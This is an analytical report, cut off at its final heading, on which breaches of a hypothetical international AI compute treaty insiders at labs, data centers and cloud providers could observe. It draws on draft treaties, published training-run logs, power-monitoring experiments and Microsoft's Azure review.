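# Which AI treaty violations insiders at labs and data centers could observe

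## What an AI treaty would forbid, and who works near a breach

An AI treaty would be an agreement among states to limit how powerful AI systems may become, or how companies and governments may build and use them. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have written drafts. All the drafts face the problem that a state that keeps the rules will want some assurance that its rivals are keeping them too. Satellites, inspectors and monitoring devices could provide part of that assurance, and insiders might provide another part. An insider here is anyone whose job gives them non-public knowledge of the activity the treaty limits, from the researcher who trains a model to the electrician who wired the building.

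Governments in late 2026 are discussing much looser commitments. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact", but the four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and don't limit computing power.

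### Computing power and how to count it

Developers train a modern AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it, using software that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

Both activities consist of huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations. One operation on numbers with a decimal point is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. These totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Compute means processing power, which people count in operations or in the chips that perform them.

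The chips are specialized and expensive. Their speed is commonly measured in "H100-equivalents", after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers connect many of them by a fast network into a cluster, which works on a single job.

Verification starts with a declaration, in which a party reports its chips, sites, training runs or test results to the treaty body. The verifier, either that body or a rival state, then checks the declaration for anything false or missing.

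### A draft with numbers in it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sees a serious risk that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards such AI. They admit that the political will for this does not exist. They would have preferred to restrict what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settled for restricting computation, measured in FLOP.

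The draft treaty prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 is legal if the party reports it in advance, gives the treaty body supervised access to the code and training data, and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. A separate cap of 10^23 applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Without that cap, a developer could keep improving one of the large models already in circulation. These limits are tight, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

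Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility open to inspection. Each party would register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of these chips within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days.

The 16-chip threshold is based largely on the FLOP limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second for all sixteen. At that rate, an unregistered cluster could cross the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10^24, so it would be poorly suited to a prohibited training run from scratch. The threshold does less to enforce the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen chips could reach in about ten weeks. A patient group could therefore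 break that cap on hardware that nobody monitors. Such a group might be very small and so have few insiders.

Article X of the draft would protect people who report breaches. Its "Covered Whistleblowers" include employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information, along with relatives and close associates who help them or face danger because of the disclosure. The breaches it names are concealed chips, undeclared data centers, prohibited training or research, evasion of verification and falsified declarations. Research leaves the least physical trace of these, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists interviews with researchers as one way to check on it. Non-disclosure agreements would have no force against a protected report, and parties would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and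 colleagues left out cash rewards, partly because governments might see them as payment for disloyalty.

A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, which requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours. In the paper, this needs consensus on an Executive Council whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of the 2025 book that gave the paper its starting point, needs only a majority. The paper's draft could also expose insiders, because the treaty body would pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. It must protect a whistleblower's name, but if only five people knew a fact, reporting it would narrow the search considerably.

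### Five breaches

Most of what such a treaty would forbid falls under five kinds of breach:

- Exceeding a compute cap. The party uses more FLOP in one training run than the treaty allows, or owns more computing capacity than its limit.
- An undeclared training run on a declared cluster. The verifier knows that the chips exist and where they are, but the party has not reported this job.
- A hidden cluster. The chips themselves are missing from the register, whether they sit in a secret building or in an unlisted hall of a known one.
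- A concealed capability result. A test shows that a model can do something that the treaty restricts or obliges the developer to report, and the developer withholds or alters the result.
- A falsified declaration. The party does report a site, a stock of chips or a training run, and some figure or fact in the report is false.

One act can fall under several of these categories. A developer that trains past 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to report the true total, so exceeding a cap nearly always involves a falsified declaration too. Concealing a capability result is mostly irrelevant under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because the treaty body's own officials would run the tests. It is relevant under a milder treaty that requires developers to test their models for risks, such as how much they help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and bars wide release until the risk looks manageable.

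### Four checks, and who would know

A rule of that sort is the leading example in the work of Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of whom worked at RAND, an American policy research organization. Their method starts from a simple division. Any large-scale use of compute is either declared or undeclared. A declared use can break the rules because the declaration is false, or because the declaration is true and describes something illegal. An undeclared use must happen either on a cluster that the verifier knows about or on one that it doesn't. This leaves a verifier with four things to establish:

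1. Declared uses are accurate. The party really did the training or inference it reported, in the way it reported.
2. Declared uses are compliant. The models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. Known clusters have no undeclared use.
4. No clusters are hidden.

If all four checks hold, no large-scale use of compute can have broken the rules. But a state that wants to cheat will look for the check it is most likely to get past, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest check. If a hidden cluster would have two hundred potential witnesses and a concealed test result only two, the two hundred don't help catch a state that conceals the test result.

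Baker and colleagues describe six ways to carry out the checks. Three rely on features built into AI chips or on devices attached to them, and much of that technology still needs to be built or tested. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. The table below condenses Baker and colleagues' list of employees who would have information about each type of violation and matches the five breaches to it.

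| Type of violation | Breaches it takes in | Employees who would have information |
|---|---|---|
| False or non-compliant declaration of a large-scale activity | Exceeding a compute cap on a declared run; concealed capability result; falsified declaration | Researchers and engineers on the declared activity; officials who order or coordinate the violation; specialists who defeat technical monitoring |
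| Undeclared large-scale use of a known cluster | Undeclared training run on a declared cluster | Researchers and engineers on the undeclared activity, or on a legal one altered to hide it; officials; monitoring specialists; staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
| Undeclared large-scale compute | Hidden cluster | Researchers and engineers, officials and monitoring specialists, as for an undeclared run; builders, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; people who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

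Nobody has yet had an AI treaty to violate, so this list is a prediction, and real events at labs and data centers can test it only by analogy. It lengthens as the breach becomes more physical. Somebody has to pour the concrete for a hidden cluster and pay for the transformers, while a false statement about a model needs only people who handle the model. (A falsified chip count is a mixed case. If a register shows 20,000 chips and the party owns 25,000, the missing 5,000 amount to a hidden cluster, and the longer list applies.)

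Many of the people in the table are also accomplices, and an official who ordered a violation has little reason to report it. Without the officials and the specialists in evasion, the only people listed for a false declaration about a model are the researchers and engineers on the project.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers on their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The "core" contributors numbered 85, 222 and 712, respectively. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably omit construction and maintenance workers, supplier staff and, for GPT-4, the Microsoft employees who supported the training with infrastructure. Some later lists are shorter. Scher and colleagues found 470 names for GPT-5, but 199 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Being listed also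 proves little about what a person knew, since someone who cleaned one dataset may have had no idea of the total FLOP used in training.

These numbers are for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, the scale Baker and colleagues study. A breach on sixteen chips could have a handful of insiders, all complicit. Even for large projects, the numbers may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, a possibility Baker and colleagues raised in 2025. By November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office was reporting Andy Burnham's view that AI development might be approaching a point where it involves little or no human work.

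### Access, recognition and evidence

To report a violation, a witness must have access to some sign of it, recognize it as a breach, and be able to point to evidence that a verifier can check. Someone who sees the sign without knowing what it means is only a partial witness. Baker and colleagues note that an employee who is unaware of any violation may still know a fact that contradicts a declaration.

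Suppose a lab declares a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, just under the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At the chip speed they assume, the run takes ten and a half days. The lab lets it continue for 23 days, which brings the total to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

An engineer who keeps the job running can see its start date, end date and number of chips, but may not recognize a breach. Jobs can overrun for ordinary reasons, and an engineer who has never seen the declared figure may think 23 days is just a long job. The dates alone would not prove a breach, because the lab could say the chips were idle half the time, which would bring the total down to roughly the cap. A log of completed training steps would be much harder to explain away, and the engineer probably knows where it is. A technician who replaces failed parts in the same hall sees only that the machines are busy.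 The executive who signed the declaration has the access, knowledge and evidence to report a breach, but is the least likely to do so.

A verifier can do more about recognition than about the other two conditions. Baker and colleagues suggest interviews in which employees either read the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise, or state facts that should match the declaration. The party would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier has secured, so that a visit would not single anyone out. The engineer would read "9 × 10^23", remember the 23 days, and have something to report without taking any files out of the lab. This works only if the engineer saw the whole job. A lab can compartmentalize a run by splitting it into stages and showing each team only its own, in which case perhaps nobody below the executives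 has a total to compare with the declared one. Baker and colleagues concede that enough compartmentalization, together with loyal staff, might defeat the interviews.

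## An undeclared training run on a declared cluster: what infrastructure engineers see

The engineer in that example could compare the log with a declared figure. If a party registers its chips honestly and then runs a job it never mentions, the declaration contains no figure for that job, and the engineer has to notice that one is missing. Nobody has documented a run like this, but developers have published detailed records of ordinary runs, which give a fair idea of what operations staff would see during a secret one. These staff include the people who look after the job scheduler, network, storage, power and cooling, and those who deal with broken machines.

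### Llama 3 as a secret run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters released that year. The model is old now, but readers can check its operations log against newer records to see which parts are out of date. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips and planned for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In the main configuration, each chip did about 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 41% of its top speed. At that rate, all 16,384 chips would finish the planned training in about 67 days and cross the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues after about 42 hours.

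Suppose Meta had declared the cluster to a treaty body but not this job. Meta's log covers 54 days of the run and lists 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, for instance to update firmware or change the dataset. The other 419, nearly eight a day, were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. All the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job until it restarts from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

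Software handled nearly all of the run's eight failures a day, and the run needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, so failures like these would give staff few chances to discover an undeclared run. Technicians still had to deal with broken parts, but they would see only part of what was happening.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same from a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and automation often handled them well. But in 37 of the 678 interruptions, the chips had produced bad numbers instead of breaking down, and engineers needed anything from several hours to several days to find the cause. In one case, they found that 32 neighboring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped to enormous values, and they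 used the parameters' place in the model to identify the faulty machine. These cases matter more to a verifier, because tracing a fault this way requires seeing how the model is laid out. An engineer who did it would know that the job was training a language model and roughly how large the model was. A secret run might have only a handful of these engineers, but each would be a better witness than a large number of technicians.

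Smaller teams have less automation, so more people handle the run directly. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers models of 2 to 40 billion parameters, describes staff submitting a new job by hand after every failure. On the 480-chip run in *LLM360 K2* (2025), hardware failed almost every week, and each time the team swapped in a server from a small pool of spares and relaunched the job. Developers also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 manual interruptions in three months across the company's language-model training, mostly to change code or try new settings. Meta's figure of three covers only repairs and leaves out everyone who was changing the model or its data.

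### A run just over the cap

The draft treaty's cap is far below the compute used to train Llama 3, so a smaller and more recent run is a better test of it. In the second half of 2025, the South Korean company Upstage trained a model called Solar Open on 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100. According to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the model has 102.6 billion parameters, with only 12 billion active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the team prepared about 19.7 trillion tokens for the main stage of training. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This exceeds the draft treaty's cap by about 40%, so the run would be illegal.

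Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the same run from the operations side. Lablup supplied the job-scheduling software and analyzed 73 days of session logs and 55 days of machine measurements. The cluster has 63 servers with eight chips each. A training session needed 60 servers at once, and the scheduler kept the job waiting until all 60 were available. The logs contain 224 sessions that used several servers. Training sessions occupied the cluster about 96.6% of the time, and the longest ran for just over nine days.

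Solar Open's training run on 480 chips needed somebody's attention nearly every day, while Meta needed three significant interventions on 16,384 chips. The software automatically retried failed sessions in twelve cases and restarted training in four of them. Staff started another 104 sessions by hand, and only 13 of those reached training. When a failure happened at night or on a weekend, the job could sit idle for many hours, in one case 53, until somebody fixed it. Operators also came to distrust particular servers and ran small jobs on them so that the scheduler wouldn't assign those servers to the large run.

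Five companies shared the work: SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Upstage built the model, Lablup managed the scheduling, Nvidia looked after the hardware, and VAST Data handled the storage. All five could query the same monitoring data. They needed this when the job took more than eight hours to load its data instead of a few minutes, and no team could find the cause from its own measurements. By comparing all the measurements on one timeline, they cut the delay to under eight minutes.

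A secret run organized this way would have had informed insiders at five employers, so a state planning one would presumably choose a single organization and split up the monitoring. But Solar Open suggests that teams that can't see each other's data may be stuck with the eight-hour delay.

### What a lower cap does to the number of witnesses

Operations staff count computing in chip-hours, each equal to one chip working for one hour. At Llama 3's rate of 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, a chip does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on 1,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 145 days on 20,000 chips.

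Meta's log gives a rough idea of how often such runs would break down. If all 16,384 chips worked for the full 54 days, the run used about 21 million chip-hours, with one unexpected interruption per 51,000 chip-hours and one significant manual intervention per 7 million. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 chips, or one per 39,000 chip-hours, so at least the interruption rate isn't peculiar to Meta. The table applies Meta's rates to runs of three sizes.

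| Size of run | Chip-hours | One way to do it | Expected unexpected interruptions | Expected significant manual interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (reporting threshold in the draft treaty) | 6,900 | 1,000 chips for 7 hours | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10^24 FLOP (cap in the draft treaty) | 694,000 | 1,000 chips for 29 days | 14 | 0.1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 20,000 chips for 145 days | 1,370 | 10 |

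With automation as good as Meta's, a run at the draft treaty's cap would probably finish without anyone making a serious repair. A run at 10^26 would need about ten such repairs and would occupy a very large cluster for nearly five months, which would be hard to overlook.

A 10^22 FLOP run that broke the reporting rule would be very hard to notice on a cluster like the one that trained Llama 3, because it could look like a routine experiment. All of that cluster's chips together could finish the run in about 25 minutes. To decide how big Llama 3 should be, Meta's researchers ran a series of experiments that each used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP.

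The estimate for the middle row depends heavily on where the run takes place. As Solar Open shows, a run of about this size on a small cluster with ordinary tools can need people every day. The same run on a slice of a large cluster, managed by mature software, might need nobody. Owners of large clusters could also do the most with a prohibited model. There may be good safety reasons for a low cap, but it leaves the verifier with fewer people to ask and makes instruments more important.

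### Signs of size

The scheduler's records are the best evidence of how much computing a job used. They show the number of chips, when each session started and ended, and which user or project requested the chips. A treaty would not need to create these records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, chip type, network layout, power draw and network traffic as data that cloud companies already collect for billing, fraud detection and running the service. Ansari rates this data as usable today, though it covers only the provider's own machines.

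Dates and a chip count are weaker evidence than chip-hours. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training run that lasted from 24 March to 13 May 2026 on up to 512 B200 chips in a Deutsche Telekom data center. Someone who knew only that would multiply 512 chips by 50 days and get 614,000 chip-hours, but the developers report about 253,000. So if a lab blames a long run on idle chips, as the lab in the 23-day example might, it could be telling the truth. Records of how hard the chips worked would show whether it was. Lablup's records show the chips were more than 99% busy during stable training.

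Power and cooling staff can also see that a large job is running, because thousands of chips start, stop and pause together. During Llama 3's training, Meta saw the data center's power draw change by tens of megawatts when the chips waited for a checkpoint or when the job started or stopped. Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. A facilities engineer who saw only the power readings could therefore report a large job but not confirm that it was AI training.

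### Signs of training

Storage staff get a clearer view. During the main stage of Solar Open's training, the cluster saved a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours. Lablup identified 523 of them over 55 days from spikes in data written to storage alone, and stored data grew by about 510 terabytes, mostly from checkpoints. Answering users' questions doesn't require saving the whole model every two hours, because the model isn't changing.

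A storage engineer can also estimate a model's size from the size of its checkpoints. Each Solar Open checkpoint was about 1,295 gigabytes. Training software commonly stores 12 bytes per parameter, four for the parameter itself and eight for two running averages that guide the next adjustment. If Solar Open's did too, the model would have about 108 billion parameters, close to the actual 102.6 billion. But only 12 billion are active at a time, and the engineer can't tell that from the checkpoint's size, so using it to estimate the run's total FLOP would give a figure about nine times too high. Chip-hours are a safer basis for that estimate.

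Network staff may be able to do better still. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for engineers who run a training platform but can't see their customers' code or settings. It uses only records from the network switches, which show which chips exchanged data, when, and how much. Chips communicate only with others in the same job, so the system can sort them into jobs. Each training step ends with a burst of traffic as the chips combine their results, and the system uses these bursts to separate the steps. In tests, it identified every training job correctly from one minute of records, and its timelines of the steps were within 0.3% of the true ones. The platform has used it since October 2024.

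Jiang and colleagues wanted to find the causes of slow jobs, so they tested their system on customers who had no reason to disguise anything. Their results still show that a network engineer with the right software can tell training from other work and count the training steps. A researcher on Solar Open would know that each step in the first stage processed 13,440 passages of about 4,000 tokens, or about 55 million tokens in total. The run would then have crossed 10^24 FLOP after about 250,000 steps. The engineer and the researcher could prove the breach by combining the step count with the number of tokens per step.

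Software can also sort jobs automatically. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network traffic and chip activity to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only where the operator cooperated.

### Reading training from electrical signals

Two experiments in late 2026 tested whether a verifier could recognize training from electricity use alone, without relying on the operator's records or staff. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked at the power draw of a whole facility. Training alternates about once a second between heavy computing, when power is high, and communication between chips, when it drops, which makes a regular pulse in the facility's total power. The pulse's frequency drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers tracked it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

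The detector was tested on a simulated facility because there were no measurements from a real one. In half of the test cases, one large training run dominated the building's power use, and in the other half, inference did. Both halves also had eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The detector received five minutes of power readings at a time. When the operator did not try to hide the training, it caught at least 96% of the runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a pulse at a fixed frequency caught 98% when the pulse held steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

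The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third. Testing each five-minute window separately at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into a much stricter test of the whole run. Some disguises partly worked, but the most effective ones made training considerably more expensive, and a full day of monitoring caught most of the runs that used them.

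The main weakness is the simulation. Its training half relies on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. The detector can pick up the pulse of a training run but can't show whether the run is legal. A facility permitted to train small models would produce similar pulses every day, so the method suits a site that has declared only inference.

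*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports real measurements, but on a much smaller scale. A probe around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current while the chip was idle, training or running inference. Kimpson then fitted a model only to recordings of permitted work, which here meant idling, reading prompts and generating text. The model was given no examples of training and raised an alarm when the current no longer resembled the declared work.

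On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 that counted, typically within 3 seconds, though 47 were easier to catch because an alarm was already on when they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Only about half an hour of that was text generation and the rest was idling, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still uncertain.

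An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm was on almost constantly when the chip did computing unrelated to AI. That is close to what a verifier wants under an agreement that requires parties to declare all their work, because scheduler records can't show whether a chip is doing undeclared work. But the test covered only one chip and one small model, and the disguises weren't designed to beat this monitor. A cluster that serves many models would have far more permitted work to record.

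Insiders would still be useful if verifiers had electrical monitoring. An alarm would give the verifier a place and a time, and inspectors could then ask the engineers on that shift what was running. That is much easier to answer than whether the lab has done anything undeclared in the past year. The monitoring also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that a bad recording can keep the monitor from raising an alarm during training, and recommends that the verifier witness the recording. If the operator cheated anyway, staff who knew what the chips were doing when the recording was made could report it.

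### Would a false project name be enough?

The scheduler, the storage system and the network switches don't record whether a run was declared. A lab could file the run under a dull name such as "search ranking refresh", and the objection is right that operations staff would probably accept it. Those who glanced at the queue would see a big job from a project they had vaguely heard of. *OmniPilot* (2026) suggests how little a scheduler's database reveals about what a job contains. Of the 500,000 jobs it covers on a shared cluster, only 903 were recognizable as using something like vLLM, a popular program for running finished models. The database records how hard the chips worked and how each job ended, but not which model was running. The jobs' scripts might have revealed more, but *OmniPilot* did not use them, for privacy reasons.

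A false project name still leaves the chip-hours in the record. Somebody also has to grant the project a thousand chips for a month. At a large company this usually involves capacity planners, who decide how many chips each project gets over the coming months and who has to wait. If the false name belongs to a real project, that project's members may find 694,000 chip-hours on their account that they never used. If the project is invented, the planners have approved a huge request from a team that nobody has met. Other researchers might notice too, because a large job needs all its chips at once, as Solar Open's did, and everyone waiting behind it in the queue has a reason to ask what it is. The run would also save a checkpoint to storage every couple of hours, and checkpoints of a terabyte each would be odd for a search ranking project.

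All of this might convince a planner that the project isn't what it claims to be. It still doesn't show that the run is missing from the declaration. For that, somebody has to compare the list of jobs with the list that the party gave the verifier, and many operations staff would never see the second list. (Staff at an outside cloud company would have even less to go on, because they see a customer's work from further away.)

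*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting, in which the data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done. The verifier checks the entries, for example by re-running part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The data center then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A capacity planner or scheduler administrator would probably have to compile the registry. If the company is hiding a run, it needs this person to leave out the hours or invent work to fill them, so they would either help conceal the run or be well placed to report it. The evidence would be easy to carry, since a few lines from the scheduler's database would give the verifier a date, a set of machines and a number of chip-hours to check against the registry.

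A party could make an undeclared run harder for insiders to detect by spreading it over several sites, because the planner at each site would see only part of the job. Scher and Thiergart expect that a cheating state would do something like this, and they think verifiers may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers.

Even at a single site, enforcing a low cap requires precise accounting. A cluster of 20,000 chips supplies 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use the whole cluster for almost five months, which could not be disguised as another project. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use less than 5% of one month's chip-hours. Ordinary clusters have far more slack than this. Lablup cites an analysis of Microsoft's clusters that found a median chip utilization of about 52%. A planner who could account for 95% of the cluster's hours would be doing well by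 normal standards, but still couldn't rule out a prohibited run every month.

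## Rented computing power: what cloud provider staff see of a customer's work

Many AI developers rent chips from a cloud provider. The provider's staff have less reason to keep a customer's secrets than the developer's own capacity planners do, because they work for a different company and may live in another country. But providers also promise their customers privacy, and keeping that promise leaves most of their staff unable to tell what the machines are doing.

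Nobody has yet investigated a cloud customer for breaking an AI treaty. The closest public case is Microsoft's 2025 review of how the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The review was about stored phone calls, not AI training, but Microsoft had to find out what a customer was doing without opening the customer's files, as any provider would under a treaty.

### What Microsoft could find out about Azure

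The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, published on 6 August 2025, prompted the review. The newspaper worked with +972 Magazine and Local Call and relied on documents and unnamed sources. It reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in Europe. The project went back at least to late 2021, when the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and wanted to move large amounts of secret intelligence material into the company's cloud.

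The documents suggest that Microsoft engineers understood the customer's data would include raw intelligence such as audio files, according to the Guardian. Some employees based in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, also appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. One source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out," because the customer would tell Microsoft that its servers were full and that the files were audio. The source refers to the customer as "we", so this is probably someone on the military side describing what Microsoft staff were told.

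Microsoft first said it had "no information" about the kind of data the Israeli military planned to store, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. Earlier that year, after previous press reports, the company had reviewed whether its products were used to target or harm people in Gaza and found no evidence that they were, according to the technology site Sify. That review didn't address what data the military stored, so it didn't necessarily miss anything. On 15 August, Microsoft opened a second inquiry. *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) described it as urgent and external.

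Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave employees the interim findings on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the reviewers never opened the customer's content. They used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including how much Azure storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

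Microsoft then switched off certain ministry subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. SecurityWeek reported that the review had "determined" that the military was using Microsoft products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith's wording is more careful, and the review was still going on. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights organizations wanted Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to abuses.

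Smith also thanked the Guardian, because its sources outside Microsoft had information the company couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft's records could show how much storage the ministry used and where, but people had to supply the rest. Once the reviewers were told what to look for, they took less than six weeks to find enough in ordinary business records to act on. By then, almost four years had passed since the meeting with Nadella.

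The company's claim of "no information" is hard to reconcile with engineers who understood that they were storing intercepted audio. The claim may have been sincere, because the knowledge was spread among a few people and never reached whoever wrote the statement. If so, a verifier who sends a provider a questionnaire could get a false answer from a company that isn't lying. Interviews with the engineers on the account might produce a more accurate answer.

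### What a provider records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposed that cloud providers act as a check on AI developers by keeping records of large AI jobs, verifying what customers report and sometimes enforcing the rules. An executive order of October 2023 had already told companies to report computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, and told American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, then proposed detailed regulations for these providers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run such a reporting scheme, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if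 a customer were trying to cheat.

*Governing Through the Cloud* lists what cloud providers know. Seferis and Fist (2026) use this list as the starting point for a detection method in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. The table shows the kinds of records they describe and what a verifier could learn from each.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it would tell a verifier |
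|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, billing address, payment details, login addresses and times | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
| Number and type of chips, and how long the customer has them | Yes, to reserve the machines | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Traffic between servers, data moving in and out, energy use | Yes, to run the equipment | Whether many chips are working on one job |
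| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers | How much of the possible computing took place, and roughly what kind |
| Code, data and training settings | No, because of customer privacy | What the customer trained, and whether it was legal |

A treaty would depend mostly on the information in the last row. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate from *Governing Through the Cloud* that chip makers would need two to four years to build in a way to prove facts about a job without exposing its code. Until then, anyone who wants the information in the last row has to ask the customer or find an employee who knows it.

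### Who at the provider would notice

Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses nearly all of that time for a single training run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Nobody has published a study of what each kind of provider employee would see in this case, so the following is an estimate based on the records above and the Azure review.

A large order usually goes through an account manager, who knows the customer, the price, the dates, the number and type of chips, and the network layout the customer asked for. Someone who wants all 1,000 chips on one fast network is probably planning to train a model, since a service that answers users' questions can run on much smaller groups of chips. The customer has probably also given a reason for the order in a meeting or an email, so the account manager is the person at the provider most likely to know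 its purpose. Microsoft's reviewers searched emails and messages in the Azure case. But account managers want to keep their customers, and in that case some of the employees who seem to have understood the project best had served in the unit that was buying the service.

Billing staff see how much computing a customer buys but less about its purpose. The invoice in this example shows 720,000 chip-hours, which is just over 10^24 FLOP at the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3. It doesn't prove a breach, because it can't show whether the customer ran one large job or a thousand small ones. Invoices are much better for ruling out a breach. An H100 running at top speed would need about 281,000 hours to do 10^24 FLOP, so a customer whose invoices add up to less than that can't have broken the cap on this provider's H100s, at least at that numerical precision. A billing clerk could do this check without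 knowing anything about AI.

Customers who ask support engineers for help have to explain what is wrong. Unit 8200 apparently had to tell Microsoft that it was short of space for audio files. A developer whose 1,000-chip job keeps freezing might have to send error logs, which often contain the names of the programs in use. A support engineer could therefore learn that a customer is training a large language model, and the ticket, the written record of the request, would be dated evidence of it. But a well-staffed customer might never ask for help, or might remove anything revealing from the logs first. To recognize a violation, the engineer would also need to know what the customer had declared.

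Data center technicians can see that a hall is full of H100s and that the machines are running hot, but they may not know which customer is using them, let alone for what. A technician replacing disks in the Dutch data centers could not have told whether a disk held phone calls or holiday photographs. Technicians could therefore give partial evidence at best of a breach on rented chips, but they could confirm how many chips were in the building and switched on, which would help if the provider had falsified its records.

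The strongest report would probably combine information from two employees who, in most companies, have never met. The support engineer can say that the customer was training a language model, and the billing clerk can say that the customer used 720,000 chip-hours that month.

### Telling training from other work by measurement

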